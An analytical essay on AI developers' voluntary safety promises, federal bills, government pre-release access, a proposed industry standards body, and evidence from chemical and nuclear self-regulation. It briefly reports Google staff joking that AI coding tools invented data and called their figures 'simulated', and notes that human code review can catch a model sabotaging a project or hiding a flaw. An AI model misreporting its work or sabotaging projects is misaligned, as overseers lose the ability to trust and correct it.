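OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). A comprehensive federal bill has stalled despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Hashim and colleagues found in December that the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. They describe two stronger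 proposals: the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Companies could support either proposal to show that they want binding rules.

### Government access and a private standards body

According to Lawfare's analysis, the June 2026 executive order sets up a "voluntary framework" under which companies give American officials access to models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice because officials then restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

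Early access could provide the independent check that safety frameworks lack. It is hard to judge whether it does, because in November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported. Outsiders can't see what the government tests for or what would lead it to stop a release, whereas companies publish their safety rules, even if they may later break them. The administration also wants companies to regulate themselves, and by October they were starting to adopt a safety framework that President Trump had laid out, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

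Demis Hassabis modelled the standards body he proposed in July on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American securities industry funds. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them and fines them, under the supervision of a federal agency. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned an AI safety group without the government oversight that Hassabis wanted. According to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* in The Information, they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies can start sooner if they don't wait for Congress, and common tests would make models easier to compare. But a company that fails a test could ignore the result or leave the group. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology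 told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants mandatory fixes when a model fails and clear channels for telling outsiders about the failure.

Developers also take a legal risk when they cooperate with rivals. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for one.

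The subscribers have a difficult case if speeches are their only evidence, because competitors can hold the same opinion without agreeing on anything. A joint standards body carries more legal risk for the companies. It should be fairly safe if it publishes shared tests and leaves each company to make its own decisions. If it decided when members could release a model, it would look more like competitors agreeing to limit supply. Government supervision would make that arrangement easier to defend, so the companies may have made it harder, by leaving the government out, to give the body the one power that would let it stop a dangerous release.

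Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be especially useful for promises that depend on what rivals do. For example, Anthropic has promised to delay a model in some circumstances to match its competitors' safety. It could keep that promise more confidently if it knew how much it may discuss with them first.

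## The arguments companies make in public, and how well they hold

AI companies often use the same six arguments to defend their safety decisions. Each is sound in some circumstances, but a company could also use it to excuse almost anything. The table lists what must be true for each argument to hold and what evidence would count against it.

| Argument | What has to be true | What would count against it |
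|---|---|---|
| Safety makes innovation possible | Carelessness costs a company more than caution does | Careless companies do as well as careful ones for years |
| Delay costs people benefits | The benefits lost by waiting outweigh the harm that waiting prevents | People can already get the same benefits from older models |
| Careful companies should be at the front | The company is more careful than its rivals, and its lead improves their safety more than it makes them hurry | Rivals ignore its safeguards, or copy its cuts |
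| Rivals' models already create the risk | Would-be attackers can get the same help elsewhere just as easily | Misuse rises when the new model appears |
| The science is young, so rules must stay flexible | Fixed rules would lock in bad tests | Most revisions loosen the rules without any new finding to support them |
| No company can do this alone | The measure works only if rivals adopt it too | The company could act alone but doesn't, or it opposes a rule that would bind everyone |

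### Safety, speed and lost benefits

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026) says that innovation rests on systems "developed and deployed responsibly from the start". This argument is most convincing where a company's mistakes hurt its own customers. People who get bad medical advice from a chatbot may stop using it, so the company has a commercial reason to test it properly. But a model that helps somebody build a weapon mostly harms people who aren't its developer's customers. The developer may lose little business, so it needs some other reason to be careful.

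Google's history doesn't clearly support the argument. According to LatestLY's *Sundar Pichai Defends Google's AI Strategy, Says Product Safety Prioritised Over Speed*, Pichai said on a podcast that Google had technology similar to ChatGPT before OpenAI released it, but held it back because it sometimes gave inconsistent or risky answers. Google sped up after OpenAI's release. It had lost the lead by waiting, and Bard still drew criticism for its mistakes. Google has since caught up, so the delay may have done no lasting harm, but it is hard to see what Google gained from it. Pichai was also explaining the decision years later, and Google had another reason to wait, because a chatbot threatened its profitable search business.

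The argument becomes an excuse when a company won't say which aim it will compromise when they conflict. Google's head of human rights policy told the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the company had to focus "equally" on bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. A manager who has to choose between a launch date and another month of tests can't use that to decide.

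Google argued against delay in its June 2026 policy paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, writing that "the greatest risk of all would be missing out on AI's life-changing benefits". Delay can do harm. If Google had kept Gemini 4 Argon from the security specialists as well as the public, the flaw it found in hospital software might have gone unfixed for longer.

Most safety delays only postpone a model's benefits, whereas "missing out" means never getting them. If a new model would bring $12 billion in benefits a year, holding it back for a month costs about $1 billion. An extra month of testing is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than one percentage point. Nobody knows the real figures, but a company that relies on this argument should at least say which benefit it expects to lose and for how long. Flood forecasts and eye screening,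 two of Google's favourite examples, don't depend on releasing its newest general model a month sooner.

Google presents its paper as a middle way between regulation that halts innovation and the "Wild West". Almost any proposal looks moderate between those two. The title of Gondwe (2026), *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, raises a related worry. If a company decides which harms count, it also has a large say in how they are weighed against the benefits.

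### Racing against careless rivals

Anthropic gives the best-known version of the argument that careful companies should lead. It wrote in its February policy that if they stopped while others carried on, "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research". The earlier two-firm example showed that this can be right, depending on how much a leader's safety work helps and how much its presence makes rivals hurry.

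The evidence that Anthropic's framework influenced other companies is mixed. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months of its own, though Google took eight months. Anthropic was also not the only cause. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he and METR were already developing and pitching the idea in 2023, and governments asked for frameworks at Seoul. Anthropic's better example is that some companies have built filters similar to its own to block help with biological weapons. These filters cost money to run and annoy some honest customers, which suggests that companies copying them want more than to look responsible.

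One company's influence can also lower standards at others. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to retain promises it wouldn't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Another problem with the argument that a careful developer should lead is that every developer can believe it is the careful one. A Google executive who accepted both the argument and the Future of Life Institute's ranking, which puts Anthropic first, ought to want Anthropic to stay ahead. A company can also use the argument to justify any cut in safety, because it can always say it needs the time or money to keep its lead. To guard against that, it would have to say in advance what would convince it that it was no longer the careful one.

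Companies also point to rivals to argue that a dangerous ability is already available. Google DeepMind argues in its framework that if other models are similarly capable and poorly protected, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This argument is soundest when anyone can download the rival's model, because nobody can recall the copies. It is weaker when the rival runs the model on its own servers, because the rival could fix its safeguards at any time, leaving Google's model easier to misuse.

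Small increases in risk also add up. If each new model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by half a percentage point, ten such models raise it by about five points.

This argument also has an inconsistency that companies seldom address. If a rival already offers an equally capable model, the public can get most of the benefits from the rival too. A company that counts only the risk its release adds should therefore count only the benefit it adds. If that benefit is small, as it often will be, the company can't also claim that a short delay would deprive the world of much.

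### Young science and shared problems

When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it said that the "science of model evaluation isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers." It had good evidence for this claim. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model would help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials finish.

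Uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether a company should tighten or loosen its rules. In May 2025, Anthropic responded to it by switching on stronger safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026, it cited the same uncertainty as one of three reasons for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. The other two were a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements that no company could meet by itself. Anthropic argued that ambiguous results make it hard to persuade anyone else to act, which is probably true but is more a point about politics than about science.

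Zhu found that most changes to companies' frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. This suggests that better science doesn't explain all of the changes, because learning more should make some commitments stricter and others looser. The science being young also doesn't justify vagueness about matters that need no research, such as who can stop a release.

Google put the last argument most simply in *A shared agenda for responsible AI progress*, a post from the time of Bard's launch: "No one company can progress this approach alone." This is plainly right for some measures. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

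But Google gave a counterexample in the same post. In 2018 it decided on its own not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition service, "even as others plowed ahead", and it presents that decision as a good one.

A company that sincerely thinks the problem is collective should support a collective solution, and Google has proposed one. Its June paper describes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", much like the standards body that Hassabis proposed in July. The organisation would set standards, check safety practices before a launch and oversee yearly audits. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Companies could respond to an auditor's findings before the report became final, and only the organisation would receive the report. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic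 approach to AI governance* (2026).

The proposal is serious, and confidentiality makes sense for details that would help attackers. But Google also writes in the paper that, until national standards exist, developers could hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Google could do that now without action by Congress or any rival, yet its framework still doesn't promise such audits.

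### How companies word their promises

Google DeepMind writes in its framework, "Where appropriate, we may engage relevant external actors, including governments". Google would keep this promise even if it never spoke to a government, because "where appropriate" lets the company decide when the promise applies, and "may" lets it do nothing even then. METR found something similar in three companies' policies, which it says "express intentions to explore accountability mechanisms". Those intentions don't commit the companies to an audit.

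Qualifications like these aren't always evasive. A rule that forced Google to consult a government about every minor update would waste everyone's time. The solution is for companies to limit their discretion and disclose when they use it. For example, a company could write, "We will offer each new flagship model to the UK AI Security Institute four weeks before release. If we don't, the model card will say why." The company could still skip the test, but it would have to tell readers why.

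A company that says "we aim to" commits only to trying, and Google's descriptions of its framework differ on whether it commits to more. Google DeepMind's website calls the framework a set of protocols that "ensure our most advanced AI models remain reliable", while the framework itself only "aims to address severe risks". More people will read the website, but Google would presumably cite the more cautious document if something went wrong.

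"We remain committed" is even vaguer. It describes an attitude and implies that nothing has changed, so it is especially convenient for a company that has just changed something. Readers can test it by checking exactly what the company had committed to before and whether that wording is still in its published commitments.

Companies also often answer questions about results by listing their safeguards. In July 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, rated the AI features in Google Search an "unacceptable risk" for children. *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* (McNeal, 2026) quotes Google's reply that its tools have "extra layers of protection" and that the institute had used "ambiguous and contrived queries". Google added that it couldn't reproduce many of the answers. This last point is a proper rebuttal because the institute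 can answer it with evidence. Citing the layers of protection doesn't address the institute's complaint that they didn't work well enough. Google could have settled more of the argument by publishing how often its own tests of children's questions produce harmful answers.

### Google's changed statement on human oversight

In 2026 Google changed a public statement about human oversight after a news site had printed it. The change was narrower than it may sound.

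404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* (2026) described complaints about AI coding tools on one of Google's internal message boards. Pichai had said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. Staff posted jokes about tools that invented data, including one that described its own figures as "simulated". Employees also said that AI had sped up coding but left other people with too much to review and test.

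A Google spokesperson told 404 Media that AI coding models were there to assist developers, but that "it's critical that we maintain humans in the loop", including the oversight of Google's engineers. After the story appeared, the spokesperson asked the site to publish a slightly different version of the statement. The new version left out the sentence about keeping humans in the loop, according to an update by the reporter, Emanuel Maiberg, which Willison (2026) quoted on 4 June.

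Google's statement was a reply to a reporter about tools for its own programmers, and Google had not withdrawn a safety policy. Nothing public shows that it stopped having people review code. The "mandatory human oversight" described in its February progress report was for a different product, its Chrome agent, and covered payments and social media posts.

Google gave no public reason for the edit. It may have decided that "humans in the loop" wrongly implied that a person approves every change to AI-written code. If so, the edit made the statement more accurate, but it also revealed that some changes go through without that approval. Or Google may not have wanted to call human review critical while selling agents that need less of it. The phrase was also awkward given the employees' complaints, since human review was one of the things slowing them down.

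The sentence mattered somewhat beyond office software because companies increasingly use AI to build new AI systems, and human review of AI-written code is one way to catch a model that is sabotaging a project or hiding a flaw. Google was able to drop the sentence by sending one message to a reporter. Readers learned of the change only because 404 Media disclosed it instead of quietly replacing the text.

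### What happened when the chemical industry regulated itself

Other industries have been making voluntary promises for much longer. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management codes that every member of their trade association had to adopt. The association relied on peer pressure and did not expel companies that fell short.

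Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996 using the government's Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and type. Then they compared members of the programme with non-members.

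Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

The study was not an experiment, so members may have differed from non-members in ways it couldn't measure. The programme may also have pushed non-members to improve, which would hide some of its benefit. But a later paper, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, also found disappointing results. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

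The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership cut their likelihood by more than half. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, AI companies' voluntary rules should work better at preventing unreliable products than at preventing AI from helping people make weapons. The argument that safety pays is also weakest for weapons.

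Research on other programmes suggests that promises work better when they are backed by sanctions or close oversight. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four trade association schemes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* and found that a credible threat of expulsion helped to keep out the worst polluters. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American factories covered by the Clean Air Act. Factories were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those with poor records were less likely to follow through, which gives little reason to expect a pledge to reform a careless company.

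The American nuclear industry is a more hopeful case. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators set up an institute that inspects and grades their plants. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that it worked because executives knew one more accident could ruin them all and a federal regulator backed it. AI developers don't yet seem to fear each other's accidents in the same way. The break-ins of 2026 led to a state lawsuit against OpenAI but didn't threaten the whole industry's right to operate.

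King and Lenox could do their study only because the law already required factories to report emissions. AI companies have no comparable reporting requirement, so a researcher who wanted to know whether companies with strict frameworks have fewer dangerous incidents would have to rely mostly on what the companies choose to disclose.

### Ethics washing, and what promises are good for

Critics call some of this activity "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing. The better version of the charge is that voluntary promises, even sincere ones, make the public and politicians feel that somebody is dealing with the problem, so they stop pressing for laws. Ben Wagner made an early version of this argument in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018). A cruder charge is that executives don't mean what they say.

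In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) found that telling voters, activists and government officials about modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less keen on strict government rules, especially when a whole industry had joined. On that evidence, a joint pledge like the one at the White House in 2023 could weaken support for legislation even if every company kept the pledge.

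The philosopher Thomas Metzinger described ethics washing in the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, of which he was a member. He helped draft "red lines" for the group, including one against lethal autonomous weapons. In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019), he wrote that industry members objected to the term, and the published guidelines used "critical concerns" instead.

Defenders of public promises reply that people can hold a company to a promise even if it was insincere. Google's staff could quote the 2018 weapons pledge back at management, and the employees seeking union recognition want it restored. Journalists could ask who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google had promised at Seoul to explain outsiders' role in testing. In its suit against OpenAI, California compares the company's public assurances with what it allegedly did. Elettra Bietti warned in *From Ethics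 Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) against dismissing all ethical work in companies because some of it is for show.

Promises can also change what a company does before anyone complains. Karnofsky calls them "forcing functions", meaning that a deadline or condition makes staff treat a safeguard as urgent. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous biology questions to meet its own standard. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist and outsiders can test them.

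This defence works only if a promise is specific enough for people to tell when it has been broken, and if they are free to say so. Breese (2026) reports in *‘Nice face of the devil’* that Sofia Liguori's resignation from Google DeepMind led the company to reverse course on silencing former staff. If Google had held firm, the next employee to notice a broken promise might have left without telling anyone. The defence is also weak once a company deletes the promise. Google deleted its promise about weapons in February 2025, so its staff can still protest about weapons but can no longer show that a contract breaks a published rule.

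A company's response when lawmakers try to make its safety promise binding can help show whether the promise is useful or just safety-washing. A company that wants to avoid regulation should resist, while one worried about careless rivals should welcome the law. Anthropic's early support for SB 53 is evidence against safety-washing. Google is harder to defend, because it says it has supported state laws that require safety frameworks but has usually asked for lighter rules than the strictest proposed.
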